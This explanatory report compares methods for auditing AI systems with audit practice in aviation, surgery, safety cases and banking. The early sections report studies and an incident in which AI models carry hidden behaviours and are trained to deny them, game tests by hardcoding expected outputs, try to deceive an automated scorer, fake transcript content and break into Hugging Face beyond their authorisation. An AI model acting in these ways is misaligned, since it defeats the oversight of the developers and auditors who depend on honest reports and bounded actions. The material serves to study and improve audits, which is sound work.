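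Both results come from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which points out that a human team can play such a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. The paper replaces the human team with an AI investigator, which examines 56 versions of a language model, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and half from documents describing it. All were also trained not to confess.

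In each experiment, the investigator could converse with the model and use one extra tool. At the end of a run, it named ten behaviours it suspected. The researchers counted the run as a success if any of the ten was correct.

| What the investigator could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text outside a chat, with many prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
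| Having it write the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of its reply for it, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work from outside the model and rely on a helper. Without the helper, they did no better than conversation. Tools that examine the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. With the stricter training, which penalised confessions directly, these tools made the investigator slightly less successful.

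Steering did harm because the models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on them. In other cases the investigator had good evidence but failed to see what it meant. One model, when given a programming problem it could not solve, would write code that merely printed the answers the tests expected and present it as a complete solution. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of competition problems, which was a strong clue, but the investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and coding. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is hard to think of the right suspicion, though easy to check one against the evidence.

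Even 58 per cent is generous for a real audit, because the scoring ignored false alarms. A developer would soon stop listening to an auditor who reported ten suspicions of which at most one was correct.

A later experiment suggests that an audit's success depends heavily on what is hidden. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) had an AI investigator audit 163 models trained to give biased answers to medical questions. Some favoured rheumatoid arthritis as a diagnosis for women, some chose aggressive treatment for the young, and some gave low doses to Asian patients. The investigator found the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily. Tools for examining the models' internals helped with race, but steering made the results worse for age. An investigator without such tools did best on models that mentioned the patient's race, sex or age in their written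 reasoning, so its success came partly from reading what the models disclosed. It also began with ten answers that showed the bias, which a real auditor would have to find first.

The way researchers plant a behaviour can also affect the result. Wang, Bau and Wallace retrained 80 models from an earlier collection, many of which had lost some general ability when their makers planted a secret rule in them. One tool for reading models' internals improved most on the models whose abilities recovered most. This is a correlation, but it means a tool's score in these tests partly reflects the condition of the test models. Nobody yet knows how well the scores carry over to aims that arise by accident in ordinary training.

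### Aiming at a suspected conflict of interest

Because it is so hard to know what to suspect, an auditor should consider who gains from bad behaviour before choosing what to test. If human reviewers rewarded the broadband agent for pleasing customers, its reward would conflict with the customer's interest when the truth was unwelcome, especially when an angry customer threatened to cancel.

Suppose customers threatening to cancel account for 5 per cent of conversations, and the agent falsely tells 40 per cent of them that their fault is fixed but is honest with everyone else. It then gives a false assurance in 2 per cent of all conversations. An auditor who runs 100 typical conversations will see about two, and may put them down to error. A report that the agent is honest 98 per cent of the time would be accurate, but would not show that the false assurances all go to customers threatening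 to cancel. If all 100 conversations involve such customers, about 40 will contain a false assurance. The auditor would need about 2,000 typical conversations to collect as many.

The same reasoning applies to explanations of a system. A supplier could correctly explain that in most conversations the agent's replies depend mainly on line test results. But the auditor needs to know what else affects the reply when the line test has failed and the customer is about to leave.

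Pursuing the wrong suspicion can make an auditor miss other behaviors, though. In one AuditBench experiment, the investigator could read conversations produced by Petri, an automated tool whose standard scenarios largely concern high-stakes sabotage. This helped it spot models that deferred to mistaken users, but it found models with a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 when it had conversation alone. Investigators who read Petri's summaries asked the models far fewer questions, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself. An auditor would be wise to keep some of the budget for ordinary conversations.

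### Watching people use the system

An auditor can watch people at work to find out whether a sound system is being used for the wrong decision. In the broadband company's sales office, the auditor might see a salesperson open the repair estimates before deciding whom to offer a renewal. The salesperson might not mention this in an interview because it seems unremarkable. The auditor needs permission to be there and enough time for people to start acting normally while being watched, and even then will miss rare events and harm that customers suffer later.

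Observation can also explain patterns that auditors find in records. The hospital researchers could tell from enrolment data that doctors had corrected little of the cost-prediction software's error. Someone sitting with the doctors might have learned whether they trusted the score, lacked the time to question it or never saw the patients it left out.

Auditors of AI rarely look this far beyond the model. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, cite an earlier count in which 57.3 per cent of measures for responsible AI examined the model and only 3 per cent the full system. They searched the literature up to late 2024 for audits of how AI systems fit with other components and their surroundings. Of 4,259 documents, 58 qualified, and nearly two-thirds of the 58 proposed a new approach instead of applying an existing one. Vadlamani and colleagues say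 that there are no good benchmarks for observing users and that it is unclear where to begin. The case for the method is therefore based more on reasoning than on trials.

Davis and colleagues use the two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, to show what a test of one component can miss. Boeing had updated the control software without adequate review, and pilots had not learned how to counter the errors it could cause. In a less tragic case, the Argentine financial company Belo lost access to the language model Claude without warning, which disrupted more than 60 accounts. Testing Claude's answers would not have revealed that risk.

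### Investigating an incident

After a failure, an auditor can work backwards from the records. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's first account, reported by Fortune (2026), the models had correctly guessed that Hugging Face held the solutions to the test. They seemed to have broken in to steal them.

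The nonprofit evaluator METR then sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another research group, to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and private reasoning, and on more than 70,000 messages and files they exchanged on an unauthorised message board. METR concluded that the agents' main goal seemed to be to understand how the automated scorer worked.

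Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They soon worked out how to produce the required answers anyway, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for using the wrong method, so they looked for a way to deceive it. OpenAI had not included such a check. An auditor who asked OpenAI how the scorer worked could have received a complete and truthful answer without learning about this belief, which existed only in the agents' reasoning.

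The logs also showed that agents often knew they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." This rules out unclear instructions as an innocent explanation.

The first account needs correcting only in degree. METR had AI tools classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack when it was busiest. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60 per cent, and finding solutions or attempts for about 30 per cent. METR warns that the two motives were often hard to tell apart and that its staff did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

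The findings also depended on which logs the investigators received. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, chosen for signs of the break-in. On their last visit they received 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set, chosen because the agent had used the message board. They learned only then that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of some project, usually referred to an agent that had been directing much of the work.

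Logs can also mislead investigators. The agents had faked small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts, apparently as experiments. The three investigators had far too much text to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model made mistakes, often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and could have misled them without their noticing. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, but it agreed the seven questions with METR and Redwood, and only one question was added at OpenAI's request. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

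The investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Investigators might also remove parts of the data and retrain the models to see whether the behaviour disappears.

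This kind of investigation can uncover any of the four failures, but only after one has caused alarm. The hospital software passed over sicker patients for years without causing anything that looked like an incident.

### How much access is enough?

Developers have good reasons to limit what outsiders see, including trade secrets, security and privacy. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access. An auditor who gets a bad answer to a query can be certain the system produced it, whereas evidence from other kinds of access is less conclusive. The same test also works on systems built in different ways, and it costs less than examining each one's internals.

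They think that access to the entire training process is often unnecessary, but they do not claim that black-box access is always sufficient. Black-box access reveals nothing about what the developer intended or whether the developer followed good practice, and it may not provide the evidence a court needs.

Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test to decide how much more an auditor needs. The auditor starts from a presumption, as a court does, and someone has the burden of disproving it. Suppose the broadband agent must restore at least 70 per cent of connections, and the auditor can telephone 100 customers. If the law presumes that the agent complies, the auditor might need to find 60 or fewer working connections to fail it, because an agent that just met the standard would do that badly only about one time in fifty. If the law presumes that the agent falls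 short, the supplier might need 80 or more to clear it, because an agent just below the standard would rarely do that well. An agent with 75 working connections would pass under the first rule and fail under the second.

Once the parties have agreed on the claim and the burden of proof, they can work out what evidence would decide it. Black-box access may be enough to test whether the agent gives rural customers worse advice. The auditor needs the training records, or an employee willing to speak frankly, to test whether the developer rewarded the agent for closing tickets.

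The most successful tools in AuditBench worked without access to the model's internals, but they required the ability to write the start of a reply or to run the model without its chat format. A customer using an ordinary chat window can do neither. A developer who offers "black-box access" may mean only the chat window, so an auditor should ask for the other options by name.

Chiodo tells Krywko that auditors "need access to people, primarily", and that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. He also worries that auditors who work alongside a company's staff will become their friends and find it hard to criticise them.

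The table compares a checklist of purpose questions with the other five methods.

| Method | Access it needs | Failures it finds best | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose questions | Staff and documents | Wrong target; wrong decision, if staff mention it | Whatever staff do not know or will not say |
| Outcomes analysis and field trials | Records of, or contact with, the people affected | Wrong target; right target hit badly | Causes; harms that nobody measures; small groups |
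| Chosen inputs | Permission to send queries | Right target hit badly; some hidden objectives | Wrong decision; behaviour that changes under test |
| Internals and training data | The model, its data and specialist tools | Some hidden objectives; gaps in the data | Wrong decision; effects on people |
| Watching users | The workplace | Sound system, wrong decision | Rare events; harm that happens elsewhere |
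| Incident investigation | Logs and staff, ideally also the models | Whichever failure caused the incident | Failures that cause no alarm |

### What the measurements are for

All of these methods can mislead, even when carried out perfectly, if nobody has said what the system is for. Suppose the broadband company runs its random trial but counts closed tickets. The agent closes 850 of its 1,000 tickets and the technicians close 700 of theirs, so the agent looks better even though the technicians restored more connections. A larger trial would make the company more confident in the wrong conclusion, because it would still be counting closed tickets.

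The problem also affects searches for hidden objectives. The AuditBench researchers knew which behaviour they had planted, so they could tell when the investigator had found it. In ordinary use, a company may want some of those behaviours. A model that always flatters the user would be a poor reviewer of business plans, but the maker of a companionship app might have asked for that behaviour. An auditor who finds a tendency to flatter does not yet know whether it is a fault. METR's investigators could judge what they found more easily because the agents had been told clearly which methods they could use.

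Vadlamani and colleagues see the lack of agreed specifications as a central obstacle to auditing. They observe that much AI safety research assumes people will recognise unsafe behaviour when they see it, which an auditor cannot measure. For one system with one job, the quickest remedy is to ask what it should achieve. If the support manager says that a customer should have a working line by the end of the process, the auditor knows what to count in a trial and which replies to mark as wrong in a test.

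## How do safety-critical industries audit with checklists?

Airlines often sell seats on one another's flights, so each needs to know whether its partners are safe. They used to send their own auditors to find out. In 2003 the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, published rules for a shared audit, the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA). A registered airline renews its audit every two years and can let its partners read the report. IATA lists over 450 registered airlines and says that sharing reports has prevented more than 6,400 redundant audits. All IATA members must be registered.

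### From a written standard to a closed finding

IOSA auditors use a checklist of written standards in eight fields, including flight operations, maintenance and cargo. IATA gives the example of a standard that requires an airline to make sure its flight crews complete familiarisation training. Under IATA's *IOSA Program Manual (IPM)* (2024), an airline conforms only if it has both *documented* the requirement and *implemented* it. An auditor might therefore find the training rule in the airline's manuals, then check the training records of some recently hired pilots and ask them what they were taught.

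The auditors must interview managers and other staff about the standards they assess. They must also watch certain activities, so IATA schedules the visit for a week when the airline is flying. Auditing one airline normally takes at least 30 auditor-days.

IATA's quality controllers then examine selected reports. They expect a reference to the airline's official documents for every tick, factual evidence for every failure, and an explanation for every "not applicable". This partly answers Barham's complaint about unsupported ticks. But a reference to a manual only shows that a rule exists, so the reader still has to trust that the auditor checked whether people follow it.

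The auditors record a *finding* if the airline fails to meet a standard and an *observation* if it falls short of a recommended practice. The airline may choose not to correct an observation. The auditors discuss each problem with the airline and try to agree on the facts. The two sides then have 45 days to agree on a corrective action plan, which must include an analysis of what caused each problem.

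An airline can close a finding only after a qualified person has verified the correction and recorded the method used, the reason for choosing it and the evidence. A new airline has 12 months to close all its findings and stays off the register until it does. A registered airline normally loses its place if any findings are still open when its registration expires, although IATA can extend the deadline in special circumstances.

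If the broadband company's auditor followed the same procedure, they would record a finding that the contract rewards the agent for closing tickets, although customers need working connections. If the supplier replied that it had rewritten the contract, the auditor would keep the finding open until they had seen the new scoring rule, confirmed that the supplier had retrained the agent on it, and read some recent conversations.

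IATA discourages airlines from suggesting that a successful audit is one with zero findings. An airline that wants to advertise a clean report has a reason to dispute every finding, and its staff have a reason to keep quiet about problems.

The standards limit what the audit can find. IATA takes most of them from its own publications and those of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation. Where a standard draws on both European and American regulations, IATA adopts the less strict requirement, so an airline can conform to a standard that the stricter regulator would consider too weak. IATA conducts every audit itself under a contract with the airline, so Birhane and colleagues would class these as internal audits.

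### Choosing what to check

IOSA auditors used to check every standard at every airline, regardless of the standard's importance. Airlines had to demonstrate minor requirements again even after meeting them in several consecutive audits, which took time auditors could have spent on more serious hazards. In 2024 IATA moved to a risk-based approach. It now ranks the standards using safety data from the whole industry, and adjusts each audit to the airline's operations, recent safety record and previous results. For example, if more aircraft worldwide are running off runways, auditors examine the related standards in depth. They may check less critical standards less often.

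The auditors also carry out a *maturity assessment* of an airline's main safety systems when the airline renews its registration. Under the old method, crew training was either ticked or not, so an airline that barely met the standard got the same result as one that studied its pilots' mistakes and redesigned its courses around them. The new assessment is meant to distinguish between such airlines, which must still conform to the standards.

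Tailored audits are harder to compare. IATA (2023) says regulators may find it harder to judge an airline's compliance if every airline has a different audit, but it notes that leading regulators are also moving towards risk-based methods. That suggests they will accept tailored audits. Even so, someone comparing two reports has to know what each auditor examined before concluding that the airline with fewer findings is safer.

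IATA's *Industry Assessment Programs* (2025), a paper for ICAO's assembly, reports that auditors found more failures to conform in the first 200 or so risk-based audits than in earlier audits. IATA attributes the increase to a more effective process. This is plausible, since auditors who look where problems are likely should find more of them, but IATA is describing its own programme and gives no figures for the increase. The number of failures also doesn't show how many could have contributed to an accident.

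Accident rates are a more direct measure of whether the audit serves its purpose. IATA (2026) reports 0.98 accidents per million flights for registered airlines in 2025, against 2.55 for the rest. Registered airlines still had 30 of that year's 51 accidents, but their rate was lower because they flew far more.

The audit may not have caused the gap. Turboprop aircraft had 4.08 accidents per million flights in 2025, and jets had 1.03. Suppose turboprops made up 4 per cent of registered airlines' flights and 30 per cent of other airlines' flights. If only aircraft type mattered, the two groups would have had 1.15 and 1.95 accidents per million flights, a difference about half the size of the gap IATA reports. Airlines also differ in their airports, weather and national regulators. A better test would compare the same airlines before and after they joined, alongside similar airlines that did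 not join.

### Watching from the jump seat

Even an auditor who interviews staff and watches them work may see them being more careful than usual. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Texas developed the *Line Operations Safety Audit* (LOSA) to learn what pilots do on ordinary flights. A trained observer sits on the jump seat, a spare seat in the cockpit, and takes notes without interfering. Analysts then look for patterns across many flights, according to the consultancy Baines Simmons' *LOSA* (2024).

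The US aviation regulator, the FAA, dates the present form of the Line Operations Safety Audit to work with Continental Airlines in 1997. Over that year and the next, researchers observed crews at three airlines. They recorded the crews' errors and also *threats*, such as bad weather or a mistake by someone outside the cockpit. Klinect, Murray and colleagues (2003) reason that crews meet threats and make errors every day, so what matters is how they manage them.

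Suppose an airline requires pilots to read the landing checklist aloud before they reach a certain height. The rule is in the manual, every pilot has taken the course, and they all say in interviews that they follow it. An observer on the cockpit jump seat notices that controllers at one busy airport often change the runway at the last minute. The pilots then have to reprogram the aircraft's computer just when they should be reading the checklist, so they run through it from memory. They catch most of their mistakes, and no one files an incident report. An auditor who checked only documents would pass the airline, and a strict inspector might blame the pilots. After reading the observer's notes, the airline might instead talk to the controllers or move the checklist earlier in the flight.

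Auditing pilots by observation only works if they behave normally while someone is watching. The FAA recommends using colleagues as observers, because frontline staff soon return to their usual habits around them. Colleagues also know what to look for. Crews take part voluntarily, and the observers leave names out of the data, so a pilot who makes a mistake has little to fear.

That protection makes LOSA an unusual audit. Birhane and colleagues' definition requires an audit to aim at holding someone accountable, but LOSA gets honest evidence because individual pilots are promised that they won't be. The airline's management is still accountable for any patterns the observations reveal. An auditor of the broadband company could similarly sit with support staff to learn how they work around the agent, and agree not to report who breaks the rules.

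### A surgical checklist with two results

Surgical teams use the World Health Organization's 19-item checklist to do their work, but researchers have studied it so closely that auditors can learn from it too. The team goes through the list in three stages: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. For example, they confirm the patient's identity and check that nobody has left a sponge inside the patient.

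In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tried the checklist in eight hospitals, in cities from Seattle to Manila, and compared patients treated before and after its introduction. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) made the same kind of comparison across the province.

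| | Eight hospitals, 2009 | Ontario, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Before | 3,733 patients | 109,341 procedures |
| After | 3,955 patients | 106,370 procedures |
| Deaths | 1.5% → 0.8% | 0.71% → 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% → 7.0% | 3.86% → 3.82% |

Deaths fell by almost half in the first study. In Ontario, both changes were small enough to be due to chance. The Ontario figures don't rule out a benefit, though, because they are consistent with anything from a fall of about a fifth in the odds of death to a slight rise.

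The hospitals may explain part of the difference. Ontario's patients were less likely to die to begin with, so there was less to improve. The eight hospitals in the first study had volunteered, and local teams introduced the list with the researchers' help. Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly but not to train their teams. The first study also had no comparison group of hospitals without the list, and staff may have taken more care simply because they knew researchers were collecting data.

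The surgeon Lucian Leape offered a simpler explanation in *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014), an editorial published with the Ontario study. He thought many of the teams had probably not used the list properly. Ontario's very high compliance figures came from the hospitals themselves.

*Implementing a Surgical Checklist* (Levy, Senter and colleagues, 2012) also shows how misleading such reports can be. Observers watched 142 operations at a children's hospital. The hospital's records showed that teams had completed the part of the checklist due before the first cut in every operation, so an auditor who sampled the forms would have reported perfect compliance. The observers never saw a team carry out all 13 items in that part, and the average was four.

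Later work suggests that the list can help when teams do use it. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015) introduced it to departments at two Norwegian hospitals in random order and compared those that had it with those still waiting. Complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 per cent. Results from two hospitals can't establish what would happen across a province, but this design is much better than a before-and-after comparison at ruling out other changes over time as the cause.

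A ticked box is only indirect evidence that somebody did the check. It is less reliable when a hospital has to publish its completion rate, because staff can tick a box in a second and skip a check that takes minutes. Nahar and colleagues found AI developers completing their responsible-AI templates after the work was done, which produces the same kind of record. An auditor who finds every box ticked should watch or repeat a few of the checks before relying on the form.

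### Asking for an argument instead of a tick

An audit can check every item properly and still miss a danger that isn't on the list. This is a serious problem for self-driving cars, because nobody can list everything a car will meet on the road. UL 4600, a standard that the US safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, therefore requires a *safety case* from the developer.

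*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. It has three parts. A *claim* is a statement about the system that is either true or false. *Evidence* is something that establishes facts, such as test results. An *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim. Large claims usually rest on smaller ones, each with its own argument and evidence.

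Suppose a developer claims that its car will stop for anyone crossing the road in a particular city centre by day. The evidence is that it stopped in all 5,000 trials on a test track. The argument is that the people in the trials looked and moved like the people in the city. An assessor can challenge that argument by checking whether the trials included any road workers in fluorescent jackets, children chasing a ball or people pushing bicycles. If they didn't, the 5,000 successes are little evidence that the car will stop for them.

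UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving cars, contains long lists of prompts for the developer to consider particular hazards, groups of people and flaws in its own reasoning. The safety case has to show how the developer dealt with each point or why it does not apply, so answering "yes" is not enough. Some prompts are mandatory, some can be skipped if the developer gives a good reason, and others are only suggestions. An independent assessor then examines the safety case. The standard doesn't set a required mileage or score, so the quality of the audit depends heavily on how well the assessor can judge an argument.

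UL 4600's prompts resemble the scenarios that helped reviewers find faults in software specifications, but they may not bring the same improvement to cars. The prompts are meant to preserve what engineers have learned from past mistakes, so they may not cover a new hazard.

A safety case covers only part of a system's purpose. A self-driving taxi that never leaves the garage would be very safe, but it wouldn't transport anyone. The same structure can support other claims. The broadband supplier might claim that its agent gets customers working connections, and offer as evidence that it closed 850 of 1,000 tickets. It would then have to write down the argument linking the two, that a closed ticket means a working connection. An ordinary checklist could record the claim and the evidence without anyone having to defend that argument.

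### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and ignited on a hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished the aircraft's safety case the year before.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, called the Nimrod aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The safety case was the best chance to find design flaws that were decades old, but it missed the most important ones. Because Nimrods had flown for more than 30 years, the people involved assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway, and the work became a matter of producing paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", and did not make this clear to the Ministry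 of Defence when it presented the work as complete. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, failed to check the work properly.

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), the safety researcher Nancy Leveson warns that people who have to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. She would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe.

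Haddon-Cave blamed the way the safety case was carried out and did not recommend abolishing safety cases. He wanted them to be shorter, easier to understand and written by the people who operate the aircraft, and he wanted to call them "risk cases" so that nobody would begin by assuming safety. His defence of the method is reasonable, since an honest team following it would have reported that most of the hazards were unresolved. But the assumption that the aircraft was safe is what Leveson's objection would lead us to expect, and a shorter document would not remove it. A better safeguard would be to pay someone to look for hazards that the safety case has missed, and to give that person the power to delay approval.

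An auditor of a company's AI system can apply the same lesson by asking how many concerns are still open and who decided the rest were closed, because a long document is poor evidence that anyone has answered the concerns.

### What regulators approve

AI makes safety cases harder to write, even for diligent teams. An aircraft part traditionally has a detailed specification, and engineers can study how it fails. But Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover many of an AI model's abilities only after training it. Developers often have no agreed correct answer to test against, so they argue that the system is no worse than the people or software it replaces, even though nobody may ever have certified those. If a company builds its product on another firm's language model, that firm may change the model after the company has finished its safety case.

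Aviation also has stricter expectations of the tests themselves. Davis and colleagues describe three conditions for aerospace audits of how components work together: independent outside auditors, a traceable process based on a standard, and tests at the level where the fault would appear. If a fault arises only when the software, the sensors and the pilot interact, the auditor has to test them together. AI audits often don't meet these conditions.

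Aviation regulators have moved cautiously on AI. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes a system that has finished learning before it flies from one that keeps learning in service. The first can be tested in a fixed form, but the second may change after the regulator has examined it. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency opened a consultation on its first detailed proposals for showing that AI in aviation is trustworthy. The proposals focus on systems that assist people or work alongside them.

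By January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised over 1,000 AI-enabled medical devices, each only for a stated intended use.

The FDA's 2018 authorisation of IDx-DR shows how narrow an intended use can be. The software examines photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. The FDA authorised it only to detect more than mild cases, in adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with retinopathy, using a particular camera. It advised against using the software on pregnant patients, among others. In a trial of 900 patients at primary care clinics, the software correctly identified 87.4 per cent of those with more than mild retinopathy and 89.5 per cent of those without it.

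An auditor can compare such a statement with what a clinic does. If the clinic has bought a different camera or started screening teenagers, the published accuracy may no longer apply. US doctors are often allowed to use an approved device in ways its approval does not cover, so the clinic may not have broken any law, but it needs its own evidence that the device is accurate.

The FDA also lets developers get some software changes accepted in advance. Under guidance it issued in December 2024, a developer can submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes how it intends to modify the software, how it will test each modification and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan, the developer can make those changes without applying again, provided the device stays within its intended use. For example, a developer might retrain the software on images from more clinics, but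 it could not turn a test for one disease into a test for another.

Even a clinic that follows the approval exactly may fail to prevent blindness. Suppose it screens 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease. The software finds 87 of them, but the nearest eye specialist is two hours away and only 40 go. The device has met its intended use, yet 60 of the 100 patients with the disease go untreated. An auditor would have to ask the specialist's office which patients came to discover this.

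## How do banks check that a model serves its purpose?

A bank can check its predictions against results more easily than most organisations can because it knows which customers repaid. A clinic, for example, may never learn what happened to the patients it referred. US regulators have published guidance on checking banks' predictions since at least 1997, when the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a bulletin on credit scoring.

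In 2011, the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued SR 11-7, their guidance on *model risk management*. In April 2026, they and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with SR 26-2. The regulators define *model risk* as the potential for adverse financial consequences from models, including from decisions based on their output. They advise banks to state what each model is for, examine its design, compare its outputs with what happened, and keep monitoring it in use.

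### Two meanings of purpose

SR 26-2 advises developers to begin with a clear statement of a model's purpose, meaning the job it does, to guide their choice of data, methods and tests. Where it explains how closely a bank should check a model, "purpose" means how much that job matters. Purpose in this second sense and *exposure* (how much the bank's decisions depend on the model's output) together determine the model's *materiality*. A bank can often put a number on exposure, such as the size of a loan portfolio, but it has to use judgement to assess purpose. The Federal Reserve considers a model riskier if it helps a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks.

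An entry in a bank's records might therefore read "Purpose: high". An auditor would learn from it how much attention the bank plans to give the model, but not what the model should achieve.

If a bank judges a model immaterial, it may do little more than list it, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it important. A bank testing a new lending model on 300 customers could reasonably call the model immaterial because so little money is involved, even if some of those customers end up with debts they cannot repay as a result. The regulators' examples of model risk are financial losses, errors in financial statements and poor decisions about risk. These are mostly problems for the bank, so an auditor who cares about the customers has to ask about them separately.

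### A model for raising credit limits

Suppose a bank has 100,000 credit card customers, each with a limit of $5,000. For several years it has used a model that accurately predicts how many of them will default in the next year, so it can set aside enough money to cover the losses. The card department now wants to use the same model to decide whose limit to double. The department's stated purpose is to offer more credit to customers who can repay it, at a profit to the bank.

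The Federal Reserve warns that a sound model "can exhibit high model risk if it is misapplied or misused", which could happen here. The bank's model predicts who will default with a $5,000 limit, but the card department needs to know who would default with a $10,000 limit. People at the bank call both "default risk", so they could easily miss the difference.

The table lists what a checklist could settle about the model and what it would leave open.

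| Step in SR 26-2 | What a checklist can settle | What needs data or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of purpose | Whether there is one for raising limits as well as for forecasting losses | Who should benefit, and how much risk is acceptable |
| Conceptual soundness | Whether the developer has listed the model's assumptions | Whether records of $5,000 limits are a good guide to $10,000 limits |
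| Outcomes analysis | Whether the bank set its threshold before seeing the results | How many customers default because of the increase |
| Monitoring | Who receives the reports, and how often | Whether a bad year is due to the model or the economy |
| Effective challenge | Whether the reviewer works outside the card department | Whether the reviewer could really stop the launch |
| Model inventory | Whether the entry mentions raising limits | Whether staff use the model for anything else |

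### Before the launch

To check a model's *conceptual soundness*, a reviewer examines its assumptions, its data, the judgements behind it and the tests the developer ran. A reviewer of the credit-limit model should ask why a customer's record with a $5,000 limit shows that she can manage $10,000.

The developer might defend the model by comparing its predictions with another model's. Regulators accept this comparison, called *benchmarking*, as a practical check on models whose theory is hard to evaluate. But if the other model was also trained on data from customers with $5,000 limits, the two could agree closely and both be wrong about higher limits. The bank may have records of a few past increases, but its staff probably gave those to the customers they trusted most, so the records would make increases look safer than they are.

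The reviewer can spot this flaw by thinking about the design, before the bank lends anyone more money. Getting somebody to act on it is harder. The Federal Reserve calls for *effective challenge*, which is critical analysis by people with the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get it changed.

Suppose a junior analyst in the card department notices the flaw. She has the expertise, but her manager's bonus depends on the launch and nobody has to answer her memo. The bank could instead hire an outside consultant, who would be more independent but might know little about credit cards. In both cases the bank could truthfully tick a box marked "reviewed". An auditor would learn more by asking which models the reviewers have rejected or changed in the past two years. If there are none, the reviewers have little influence, unless the bank's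 developers are exceptionally good.

To keep reviewers independent, the regulators' 2011 guidance suggested tying their pay to the quality of their reviews and to how critical and unbiased they were, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's memo *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance asks only for "sufficient independence".

A bank generally validates a model before using it, but the regulators accept exceptions for reasons such as an urgent business need. In those cases, they expect the bank to consider extra controls, such as limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. For example, the card department might start with increases of $500.

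### Comparing predictions with results

Suppose the bank's rule is to investigate when total defaults exceed the model's predictions by more than 10 per cent. It finds 20,000 customers with a predicted default risk of 2 per cent, doubles the credit limits of a randomly chosen half, and leaves the others unchanged. After a year it has these results.

| Customers | Number | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
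|---|---|---|---|
| Not eligible for an increase | 80,000 | 2,600 | 2,600 |
| Eligible, limit unchanged | 10,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Eligible, limit doubled | 10,000 | 200 | 400 |
| All customers | 100,000 | 3,000 | 3,200 |

Total defaults are less than 7 per cent above the prediction, so the model passes. But customers whose limits the bank doubled defaulted twice as often as similar customers with the old limit. Because the bank chose them at random, the higher limit is almost certainly the cause. The Federal Reserve describes outcomes analysis as assessing performance against both the model's objectives and its business use. Here, that means separately checking the customers whose limits the card department changed, because good predictions for the other 90,000 keep total defaults close to the prediction.

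If the results are poor, the regulators suggest that a bank consider adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping the model. The wrong adjustment could make this problem harder to see. If the bank raised every prediction by about 7 per cent to bring the total to 3,200, the model would still predict only about 213 defaults among customers with doubled limits, who actually had 400, and it would predict too many among everyone else.

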